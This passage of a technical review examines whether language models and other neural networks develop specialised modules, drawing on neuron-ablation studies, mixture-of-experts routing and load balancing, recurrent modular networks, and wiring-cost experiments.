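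The 46 tasks belonged to four domains, and neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

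Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, for instance "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the pairs in which it solved both problems. They also dropped a task for any model that solved fewer than 60% of the task's pairs, compared with the 25% that guessing would solve.

They then had to find the neurons that mattered for each task. In their usage, a neuron is a hidden unit in one of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each word's representation between the attention steps. The models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million such neurons. The direct test would replace one neuron's activity with its value from the other version of the problem, see how the answer changed, and repeat this for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together:

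1. Run the model on the original problem and record each neuron's activity at the last position before the answer.
2. Run it on the alternative problem and record the same activities.
3. Compute a gradient for each neuron, which is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative changes as that neuron's activity changes.
4. Multiply the difference in activity by the gradient.

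In symbols, with m for the preference and zᵢ for the activity of neuron i,

scoreᵢ = (zᵢ original − zᵢ alternative) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2.0 after "The keys on the table" and 0.5 after "The key on the table", and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the preference for "are" over "is". Its score is the difference in activity times that effect, or 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron scores 0 if its activity is the same in both sentences or if it has no effect on the verb.

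The method assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activity, so it can be wrong for large changes if that assumption fails. Han and colleagues therefore used it only to choose neurons, which they then tested by ablation. For each task, they summed each neuron's scores over all pairs and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

They measured overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both tasks by the number selected for either. The average was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If 1,000 neurons are selected for each task, that means about 229 shared neurons within a domain and 58 across domains, compared with about one for two random selections. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, but even tasks in the same domain have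 mostly different top neurons.

For the ablations, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activity while the model worked on a second task. The replacement values came from the alternative version of the second task's problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The averages for each domain were as follows.

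| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of all the pairs within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally gives a loss of about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the losses was not statistically significant. The evidence is strongest for language, where ablating the domain's neurons damaged other language tasks about 44 times as much as it damaged reasoning.

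The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing the neurons' activity with values from the alternative problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas replacing it with its average only removes the information. Han and colleagues also tried the average in one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B. The loss within the domain fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were smaller still, so the neurons remain specialised, but physical reasoning evidently relies on much more than its top 0.1% of neurons.

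Most of the top neurons for each of the four domains were in the same middle and late layers, though language also had many in the early layers. The modules, if that is the right word, are therefore intermingled sets of neurons rather than separate stages of processing.

### Are the top neurons representative?

The results depend a good deal on the 0.1% cut-off. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cut-offs, measuring overlap in all six models but accuracy losses only in Qwen2.5-32B. They measured these losses by ablating one domain's neurons and testing the model on either the same domain or the others.

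| Neurons selected | Overlap within | Overlap across | Loss within | Loss across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains was statistically significant at every cut-off, but the ratio of the two overlaps fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues reply that the most important neurons are the most specialised, and that a wider selection adds weakly involved neurons which many tasks share. They also say that larger sets overlap more by chance. But chance explains only part of the rise, since two random selections of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%, much less than the observed 10.2%.

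The ablations are good evidence that the shared neurons matter. Ablating the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% more than doubled the loss within a domain, so the additional neurons contribute to the tasks. It also raised the loss in other domains eightfold. Each domain probably has a specialised core inside a much larger group of neurons that serve several domains.

### Shared words and shared templates

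Tasks in one domain also resemble each other on the surface. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. The neurons might therefore reflect the topic of a problem without taking part in the reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested in two ways whether similar prompts could explain the pattern. They first grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. The best alternative, a network called SBERT that represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and a count of shared words scored 0.12. They then checked whether tasks in the same domain still shared extra neurons after allowing for prompt similarity. They did, although the effect was only 0.14 with SBERT, against 0.38 to 0.47 with the cruder measures.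 Meaning therefore accounts for a sizeable part of the pattern. Controlling for meaning may be too strict, however, because a good representation of a sentence's meaning will include what kind of problem it poses.

Their second answer is a comparison with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It solved 77% of the language pairs but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones, mostly because it ranked the same answer higher for both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, but this difference nearly vanished without the language tasks. GPT-2 can represent words about objects and feelings, so words alone did not produce the division between kinds of reasoning.

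This rules out the simplest version of the objection. But GPT-2 is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models, and attribution patching can find very little in a model that doesn't respond to the difference between two problems. A better comparison would be a model of similar size to the others that interpreted the problems correctly but failed to solve them.

Templates are harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same format, in which the model sees two solved examples and must then label a new scenario. Han and colleagues kept the examples the same in both versions of a problem, so neurons that only process the format should score near zero. But neurons that match the new scenario to one of the two labels would still score highly, and they could be the same in all seven tasks even if they have nothing to do with physics. Some social tasks, including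 moral judgement, also have two solved examples. The overlap between those and the physical tasks would help show how much the format matters.

### Earlier results on language and reasoning

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network by comparing its response to sentences with its response to strings of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this test to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 of each and selected the units whose activity differed most between the two. In ten of the models, they set the top 1% of these units to zero. A model that had continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" now produced strings such as "foxfool foolfool", while zeroing random units left the sentence intact. Even zeroing 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on grammar tests.

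The same procedure found units specialised for difficult reasoning in only three of the ten models, and units specialised for understanding other people's beliefs in only four.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the language result. A few units in these models have activity up to 20 times larger than that of others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity will tend to select these units, and just storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Zeroing them might therefore cause general damage that only looks like a loss of language. Zeroing random units is a poor control because a random sample will rarely include these units. Han and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, replaced their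 activity with realistic values and found that reasoning survived.

Hanna and colleagues took a different approach. They started from a distinction that Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) drew in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, while functional competence is using language for things like reasoning and recalling facts. Hanna and colleagues compared five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections that can do the task alone. They tested a circuit by feeding every connection outside it with activity from the alternative problem, and calculated its faithfulness as

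F = (circuit's score − score on the alternative problem) / (full model's score − score on the alternative problem)

If the full model scores 0.9 in favor of the right verb, and the alternative sentence reverses this to −0.9, a circuit that scores 0.63 has a faithfulness of (0.63 + 0.9)/1.8 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached 0.85, and ranked candidates with a more accurate variant of attribution patching.

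The circuits overlapped little, and the overlap did not follow the formal–functional division. Median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Circuits for closely related tasks overlapped more, with an overlap of 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to. Every circuit included all the model's MLPs, which Hanna and colleagues describe as a shared backbone.

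A second measure, the faithfulness of one task's circuit when used for another task, gave a different result. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between formal and functional tasks. Grouping tasks by these values separated the formal tasks from all the functional ones. The two measures can differ because overlap counts every connection equally, while a few important shared connections may be enough to do part of a task. Still, a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another, far less than we would expect if they shared a common language module.

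These results conflict less with those of Han and colleagues than they seem to. A circuit that must recover 85% of the model's performance includes many weakly involved parts, and Han and colleagues found that the differences between domains shrank when the comparison included such parts. Circuits can also share every MLP but use different neurons within each one. Hanna and colleagues studied smaller models and grouped several kinds of reasoning together as functional. They also included the attention heads, which move information between words and which Han and colleagues left out.

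Researchers disagree less about narrower abilities. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues reported that several kinds of grammatical agreement depend on common units, the sort of reuse that Csordás and colleagues failed to find in small networks. For broader abilities, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, found units that favoured language strongly (a gap of 1.39 standard deviations between average responses), mathematical reasoning less (0.54), and reasoning about beliefs only slightly (0.15). But they had trained their model to give neighbouring units similar responses, so it can't serve as a baseline free of modular bias.

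### Is modularity a general property of intelligent systems?

Han and colleagues suggest from their results that if brains and language models both developed separate parts for language and for each kind of reasoning, intelligent systems in general may tend towards modularity. They compare this to how biologists treat wings in both bats and birds as evidence that wings are a good solution to a common problem.

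Specialisation can evidently arise without pressure to save energy, since nothing in a language model's training objective penalises active neurons. One theory holds that brains specialise to conserve it, because using a few neurons for each task takes less energy than using them all. Han and colleagues suggest that interference is the real cause. A model that has to follow a detective story needs grammar, deduction and an understanding of motives at once, and these would interfere with one another if they shared neurons. During training, improving one could also damage the others.

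But they did not vary the amount of interference, so this remains a hypothesis. The double-addition networks are a reason for caution, because they kept two computations apart when sharing would have been more efficient. A division of work can therefore form without being useful. Language models fit the interference account better, since all their tasks share the same inputs and outputs. But Han and colleagues have not shown that a less modular model of equal size would perform worse. They leave the link with performance to future work, and cite language models with brain-inspired experts as an early sign of benefits.

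The comparison with bats and birds also assumes that the two cases are independent. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people may write about arithmetic, objects and feelings in ways that reflect how their own minds are organised. A defender of the comparison can answer that text does not specify any wiring, and that arithmetic differs from judging emotions no matter who writes about it. Both could be true, and evidence from systems that learned without human text would help to separate them. The face and object networks provide a little of this evidence, although people still chose and labelled their categories.

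The six models are also not independent cases, because all are transformers trained by gradient descent on similar material. In Yang's recurrent networks, the activation function alone largely determined whether modules appeared at the level of units, so a different design might solve the same tasks with much less visible specialisation.

The match with the human brain is looser than the match among the models. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, and that they assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what each network generally does. They also set the clustering method to produce four groups. The results matched the expected groups well, but this does not show that four is the natural number, or that formal reasoning is one module rather than separate ones for arithmetic, logic and code.

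## Do modules built into the architecture take on distinct jobs?

Ordinary networks often divide their work without being designed to, but Csordás and colleagues found that small ones learned the same addition operation twice instead of reusing it. Building modules into the architecture might fix this. In small networks with known tasks, such modules usually specialise only partly. They divide the work cleanly mainly when the designer assigns their jobs or leaves them little room to do anything else.

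### The case for sparse knowledge and a narrow workspace

In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) argue in detail for building in modules. They note that the sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions only a few concepts yet predicts the ball's position well. Rules this simple and reliable are hard to find for pixels, such as a rule that predicts one pixel of a photograph from three others. They conclude that the knowledge people can put into words is sparse, meaning that each relationship connects only a few of the many variables.

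Sparsity makes learning much easier. To describe 100 yes-or-no variables without assumptions, a learner needs a probability for each of 2^100 combinations. If 200 relationships between pairs of variables are enough, it needs 200 four-entry tables, or 800 numbers.

Goyal and Bengio add that each relationship should correspond to an independent mechanism in the world, so that knowing how one works gives no information about how another works. When several balls bounce around a box, each ball's path depends on the others only when they collide. If one mechanism changes, a learner with a module for each mechanism has to retrain only the corresponding module. The mechanisms should also be generic. A rule about falling should apply to any ball, just as "hungry people look for food" applies to people other than John. The double-addition networks lacked this kind of reuse.

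Their proposal for how modules should communicate comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed to explain consciousness. On this theory, the brain contains many specialists that work in parallel and share a small working memory, the workspace. Attention selects a few specialists that may write to the workspace, which broadcasts its contents to every specialist. The workspace's small size suits sparse knowledge, in which only a few variables need to interact at a time. It also pushes the modules towards a common message format. For example, a module that reacts to fire needs the same message whether a smell module or a vision module detects the fire. A common format allows one module to replace another and the network to combine modules in ways not seen in training.

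One objection is that sentences are short because listeners supply the rest. The prediction about the ball, for example, assumes that it isn't a helium balloon and that there is no table in the way. The sparsity may therefore be a feature of language more than of the world. Goyal and Bengio partly accept this. They write that words mostly point to knowledge that people can't articulate, and they propose the sparse structure only for the part people can put into words. Perception would need a different kind of network.

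They also concede that knowledge can be divided into modules in a huge number of ways, so the advice to be modular isn't enough to identify the right division. They expect a good bias to matter less when data are plentiful, because more data can make up for its absence. Their argument is strongest for tasks that change often and offer few examples of each change.

### Modules that compete for input

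Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) had already built a network along these lines in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*. If k processes in the world run independently, a recurrent network that keeps them completely separate must divide its units into k groups and set every weight between groups to zero. These weights make up a fraction (k − 1)/k of its recurrent weights, or 90% for ten processes. An ordinary network has to learn all these zeros from examples.

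Goyal and colleagues build the zeros in. They replace one large recurrent network with several small ones, each with its own weights. Ten modules of 60 units have 36,000 recurrent connections between them, compared with 360,000 in a single network of 600 units. The modules then compete for the input at every time step:

1. Each module produces a query from its current state, a list of numbers that represents what it is looking for. Each element of the input has a key, which represents what that element contains. The network also adds an empty element made of zeros.
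2. Each module compares its query with the keys and divides its attention among the elements accordingly. The modules that pay the least attention to the empty element win, and the designer sets the number of winners.
3. The winners read the input in proportion to their attention and update their states. The other modules keep their states unchanged.
4. The winners use a second round of attention to read from the states of all the modules, and add what they read to their own states.

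The attention in step 2 uses the formula

attention = softmax(q·Kᵀ/√d)

where q is the module's query, K contains the keys and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for higher scores. The key of the empty element is also all zeros, so its score is always 0. If there is one real element with a score of s, the module pays a share 1/(1 + eˢ) of its attention to the empty one. Three modules with scores of 2, 0 and −1 would pay it 12%, 50% and 73%. If two modules may win, the first two update and the third waits.

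Because a module's query depends on its state, earlier inputs can change what the module attends to. A module that isn't selected keeps its state unchanged, and the selected modules can still read from it in step 4. The design follows the workspace idea in updating only a few modules at a time, but its modules read from one another directly instead of through a single shared memory.

Goyal and colleagues report that when a sequence contains independent patterns, different modules become active for different patterns, and that the network then performs better when some of the patterns change. This activity shows when the competition selects each module, but it is weaker evidence about what the module computes, because two modules that are active at different times could be doing the same thing, like the two adders that Csordás and colleagues found. Goyal and colleagues also expect competition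 to produce independent modules only if independent processes generated the data. Many real datasets may not meet that condition, and nobody can check it for most of them.

### Routing in mixtures of experts

Large language models with built-in modules mostly use a simpler design, the mixture of experts. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes its two components as a set of expert networks and a gating network that chooses which of them should process each input. In a language model the inputs are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the gating network is usually called the router. It gives every expert a score, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and runs only the few experts with the highest probabilities. The output is

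y = Σ pₘ(x)·Eₘ(x)

where Eₘ(x) is the output of expert m for the token x, pₘ(x) is its probability, and the sum runs over the experts that the router chose.

The design's main attraction is that it saves computation. If a layer has 64 experts and each token uses two, the model has 64 experts' worth of weights but runs only two experts per token. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* also likens the design to the brain's specialised regions, but this is an analogy between two designs, not a finding about trained models. The modules are called "experts" before training, and the formula doesn't require them to specialise.

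The formula gives one reason for collapse. If the output of expert m changes slightly, the model's output changes by pₘ times as much, so the expert's training signal is also proportional to pₘ. Other things being equal, an expert with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times as much signal as one with 0.1, and an expert that the router didn't choose gets none. A small early lead can therefore grow into collapse, as in the add-or-multiply example.

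### A test with known rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from rules of their own, so they knew the correct division into modules in advance. In the simplest version, a network receives two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a cue c that selects one of R rules. Each rule is a different weighted sum:

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

If a rule has α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 2. A second kind of data suited attention networks. Its rules determined which other items in a sequence to look up and how to combine them. A third kind suited recurrent networks, and its rules updated a running state in different ways. In both the second and third kinds, the rule could change from one item in the sequence to the next.

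Mittal and colleagues compared four designs. The modular designs always had as many modules as rules, and they summed the modules' outputs, each weighted by its module's share.

| Design | What sets each module's share |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is only one network |
| Modular | The modules themselves, using the numbers and the cue |
| Modular-op | A gate that receives only the cue |
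| GT-Modular | The researchers, who assign one module to each rule |

The last design, an oracle, shows how well a network performs when its modules specialise perfectly, which a designer could arrange only by knowing the rules. A large enough monolithic network could compute anything the oracle can. Training used new examples at every step, so no network could fail by memorising a small training set. If the oracle does better on familiar kinds of data, it must be because training finds a good solution more easily when the work is already divided among the modules.

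Mittal and colleagues compared about 20,000 trained models. They varied the number of rules from 2 to 32, used five network sizes, and had the networks output either a number or only its sign. For each setting, they drew several sets of random rules and trained each network from several starting points.

### Measuring collapse and specialisation

The recorded activation matrix A shows how a network divided the rules among its modules. Each entry A_rm is the average share of module m when rule r applies. In a simplified version of one reported case, module 3 never activates and module 4 covers two rules.

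| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the rules are equally common, the modules' overall shares p(m) are the averages of the columns, which are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5. One of the two scores for collapse looks at the least used module:

C = 1 − R × min p(m)

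In this case it is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the worst value. The other score accounts for the underuse of all the modules, so it distinguishes one idle module from several.

The alignment score measures how far the matrix is from perfect specialisation. A perfect matrix has a single 1 in every row and every column, so that each rule has a module to itself. Mathematicians call this a permutation matrix. The score is the distance to the nearest one:

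s = min d(A, P)

where P ranges over all permutation matrices and d adds up the absolute differences between entries and rescales the total. Dividing by 2R, the largest total possible, gives a scale on which 0 is perfect. The nearest permutation matrix to the example moves rule 3 from module 4 to module 3. That changes two entries by 1 each, so s = 2/8 = 0.25.

A third score uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing the active module reduces uncertainty about the rule. The score is 1 − (mutual information / log R), so 0 is again perfect. The table compares the example with a perfect division and with an even mixture, in which every module contributes a quarter of the output under every rule.

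| | Collapse | Alignment | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect division | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One idle module | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The even mixture has no collapse and no specialisation, so a network can use all its modules equally without any of them taking on a distinct job.

### What end-to-end training found

The oracle performed best in most of the comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. It also learned faster. The ordinary modular networks generally beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With just a few rules, the monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better.

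Learned gates were far from matching the oracle's division of rules among modules. Some modules did too little (collapse), others covered several rules (poor specialisation), and both problems got worse as the number of rules rose. A gate that chose the modules' shares at random avoided collapse entirely, but its modules didn't specialise.

An ordinary gate might go wrong by reacting to x₁ and x₂, which are irrelevant to the choice of rule. The gate in Modular-op received only the cue, so it only had to learn to send each cue to a different module. This reduced collapse somewhat and made the modules slightly more specialised, but they still fell far short of the oracle, so distracting inputs were only a small part of the problem.

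A more likely explanation is that one module gets ahead of the others on two rules early in training. Each module also receives the cue, so this module can learn to tell the two rules apart and handle both. Once it handles both reasonably well, moving one of them to an unused, untrained module would raise the error at first, so training in small steps that reduce the error is unlikely to make that move.

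The scores count a module as specialised only if it serves one rule, so they miss networks that divide the rules into shared steps. If the rules are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, for example, one module could always output 2x₁ while the other outputs 2x₂ or −2x₂ depending on the cue. Weighting each output by one half gives the right total for both rules. The modules have distinct jobs, and the first computes a sub-process that both rules use. But the activation matrix is an even mixture, which for two modules gives the worst possible alignment. Some networks may therefore have been better organised than their poor scores suggested, although few can have found a division as good as the oracle's, or they would have performed as well as the oracle did.

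Mittal and colleagues also used the same generic training settings for all models instead of tuning them, so better settings might narrow the gap. They gave every network the right number of modules, which made the problem easier than it would be in practice.

### Load balancing

Mittal and colleagues suggest load balancing as one possible remedy for collapse, though they didn't test it. This is a penalty for using modules unequally. A common version, from the Switch Transformer of 2021, adds a term to the training error that is proportional to

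R × Σ fₘPₘ

where R is now the number of experts, fₘ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert m, and Pₘ is the average probability that the router gives it. The router can lower the penalty by reducing Pₘ for the experts with the most tokens. Some of their tokens then go to neglected experts, which start to receive a training signal and improve. This breaks the cycle that leads to collapse. Even use also has a practical benefit, because the processors that hold different experts stay equally busy.

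With four experts, the penalty term is 4 if every token goes to one expert with certainty. For the matrix with one idle module, it is 4 × (0.25² + 0.25² + 0² + 0.5²) = 1.5. A perfect division of four equally common rules gives 1, the best value for a balanced router, but so do the even mixture and a router that sends tokens to experts at random. Load balancing penalises collapse without rewarding specialisation, so any specialisation has to come from the rest of the training objective.

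The load-balancing penalty can even work against specialisation when some jobs are more common than others. Suppose that 90 of every 100 problems are additions and 10 are multiplications, and that a network has one expert for each. The penalty is 2 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.64, and the router can reduce it to 1 only by giving each expert 50 problems. If the multiplication expert keeps all 10 multiplications, it must also take 40 additions, which make up four fifths of its work.

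Strict load balancing requires equal use of the modules, which Mittal and colleagues' adaptation score penalises when some rules are more common than others. The score measures whether each module's share of use changes to match how common the rules are. If four rules make up 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the data, a perfectly specialised network uses its modules in those proportions and scores 0. A network that keeps every share at 25% scores 0.45 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.9.

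How much experts specialize also depends on how much data the router has to balance its choices over. If each small batch must be balanced and one batch contains only computer code, every expert has to process code. Over a larger and more varied sample, one expert could take most of the code and others most of the poetry, and the totals could still be equal. A designer can also weaken the penalty, but this increases the risk of collapse.

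Balancing does not always harm the division of work. With many more than two experts, the router could split the additions by type, say into small and large numbers, and give each type to a different expert. The experts would then be equally busy and still specialised, but for narrower jobs than a designer might have intended.

### Two modules with an adjustable link

In all these designs, a gate chooses among modules. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used no gate and asked whether separate wiring is enough to produce separate functions. Their networks have two recurrent modules of n neurons each. Each neuron connects to every other neuron in its own module, but only a fraction p of the n² possible connections from one module to the other exist in each direction.

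The network receives two handwritten digits. If both are odd or both are even, it must identify one of them, and otherwise it must identify the other. A second output requires the opposite choice, so that neither digit matters more. In the basic design, each module receives one digit and has its own output. An efficient division of labour would be for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

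Béna and Goodman used three measures of specialisation:

- Probing: they froze the network and trained a new one to name a digit from the activity of one module.
- Ablation: they trained a new readout to name the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module and measured the loss of accuracy.
- Correlation: they compared a module's activity across pairs of inputs that shared one digit, to see how closely the activity followed that digit.

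They put each measure on a scale from 0 (no link between the module and the digit) to 1. They then subtracted a module's value for the second digit from its value for the first, and took half the difference between the two modules' results:

F = |F₀ − F₁|/2

Suppose a probe of module 0 identifies the first digit with 95% accuracy and the second with 55%, where chance accuracy is 10%. The rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.5, so F₀ is 0.44. If module 1 shows the reverse pattern, F₁ is −0.44 and the network's specialisation is 0.44. If both probes are more accurate on the first digit by the same amount, the specialisation is 0.

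These three measures show where the network holds information about each digit, but not whether it uses that information. None of them removes a module and then tests the network on its original task, and even the ablation measure depends on a new readout. Still, all three gave similar results.

The wiring turned out to be a poor guide to specialisation. For two modules of this kind, the graph modularity is

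Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

so it runs from 0, when the modules are fully connected to each other, to 0.5, when they are not connected at all. With 25 neurons per module, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which most researchers would consider very modular. It rose steeply only when Q was close to its maximum.

The number of connections between modules helps to explain this. Q is 0.4 when p is about 0.11, which still leaves 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. The task needs only one bit, but these connections can carry much more, including which digit the other module saw. Specialisation seems to depend on whether the connections between modules can carry enough information to make the modules alike, and Q does not measure this because it depends on the proportion of connections that cross.

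Béna and Goodman then varied the design, the size of the modules and the data.

| Condition | Effect on specialisation |
|---|---|
| Each module receives only its own digit | Higher |
| Both modules receive both digits | Lower, and mainly dependent on module size |
| Few connections between modules | Higher, especially with separate inputs |
| The two digits are often the same | Prevents it |
| The inputs are letters from two separate sets | Higher |
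| A layer of five neurons before the output | Higher |
| Each module has its own output and the more confident one decides | Lower than with a shared output |

When both modules receive both digits, specialisation appears only in small modules, at about the point where one module no longer has the capacity to recognise both digits. Larger modules can each learn both, and the training objective doesn't penalise this. When the digits are often the same, recognising one helps predict the other, so there is less work to divide between the modules. There is more to divide when the inputs are letters from separate sets, because learning to recognise one set helps less with the other.

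With separate outputs, one module often made most of the decisions while the other supplied it with context. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman accept that deciding and supplying context could count as distinct jobs, a division their measures would miss.

They also found that specialisation changes while a network runs, so one overall score for a module would miss these changes. They measured specialisation at each time step in networks with separate inputs and a shared output. When the images stayed the same and many connections linked the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. When the images had changing noise, it kept falling, because every step brought new information to exchange. In another experiment, each digit appeared at a random moment. While only the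 first digit was visible, both modules came to represent it. When the second appeared, each module at first represented its own digit, but this division then faded.

The networks were very small, and the measures covered only the two modules that the designers had defined, so they would have missed a functional division that cut across those modules, for instance along subspaces. The result about scarce resources doesn't imply that large networks should lack specialised parts, because scarcity depends on how much a network has to learn. A language model with millions of neurons may still lack room for everything in its training text.

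### A language model with assigned experts

A designer can also decide in advance what each module should do and train it accordingly. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. To build their model, MiCRo, they divided each layer of a pretrained language model into four experts named Language, Logic, Social and World, which correspond to four networks in the human brain. A router distributes the tokens among the experts.

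*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (MiCRo) describes further training in ordered stages, a curriculum meant to make each expert specialise in its domain. This avoids a problem in Mittal and colleagues' networks, where the modules and the gate started learning together, so the gate had no good basis for choosing between untrained modules. If the experts already differ, a router can reduce the error by sending a logic problem to the expert that is better at logic. MiCRo therefore tests whether experts keep the jobs they are assigned. It can't show that they would have taken on those jobs without being assigned them.

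The main evidence that the experts matter comes from ablations, in which removing one substantially reduces performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that removing the least relevant expert, such as the Social expert for mathematics problems, can improve the results. The Social expert may interfere with mathematics, but a simpler explanation is that the router had been sending too few tokens to the Logic expert. In their public demonstration, the *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, disabling an expert redistributes its share of the tokens among the other three. If the ablations worked the same way, removing the Social expert would have sent more tokens to the Logic expert.

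The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. On MMLU and BBH, two large collections of test questions, the ablation score is the best from five versions of the model, the intact one and four with one expert removed, so it can't be lower than the intact model's score. If the five versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would still average about 1.2 points above their true level. A comparison model, MoB, was scored the same way, so comparing the two ablated results is fairer than comparing either with an intact model.

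AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked MiCRo with the tests neuroscientists use to locate functions in the brain, which AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues had earlier applied to ordinary language models. In MiCRo, these tests should select units in the expert trained for the matching domain. They mostly did, but the test for reasoning about other people's beliefs didn't select units in the Social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples in that test.

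If they are right, the test can miss a module even in a model whose designers know where it should be. Its failure to find units for reasoning about beliefs in six of the ten ordinary language models would then be weak evidence that those models lack them. Alternatively, the Social expert may do less social reasoning than its name suggests. Removing each expert in turn and comparing the losses on social and non-social problems would help to decide between these explanations, because that comparison doesn't depend on the test finding the right units.

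## Can costs or noise during training make modules form?

A designer who builds modules into a network has to decide how many there are and where each one begins and ends. The alternative is to start with an ordinary network and train it in a way that favors some arrangements over others. Researchers have tried this by penalizing connections, penalizing activity, and adding noise. Several of these methods produce clear modules on small tasks with known parts, but the most common penalty, on squared weights, does not.

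### The cost of wiring

The idea of a wiring cost comes from biology, where longer nerve fibres take up more space, use more energy and delay signals more. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether a wiring cost alone could make networks modular. An earlier attempt, with networks that learned during their simulated lifetimes, had worked with one learning algorithm but not with others. Clune and colleagues used simulated evolution instead. Starting with random networks, they copied the better ones with random changes for 25,000 generations.

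Each network received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as an object, and the network had to determine whether both sides contained one. The task divides easily, since a network can check each side separately and then combine the answers. In one set of 50 runs, only accuracy determined which networks were copied. In the other set, the total squared length of the connections also counted, but only a quarter of the time.

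| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Graph modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a unit that solved each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

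The last two rows come from further runs, in which Clune and colleagues took networks with perfect accuracy and changed their task. The modular networks already had the parts they needed for the new task and only had to combine them differently.

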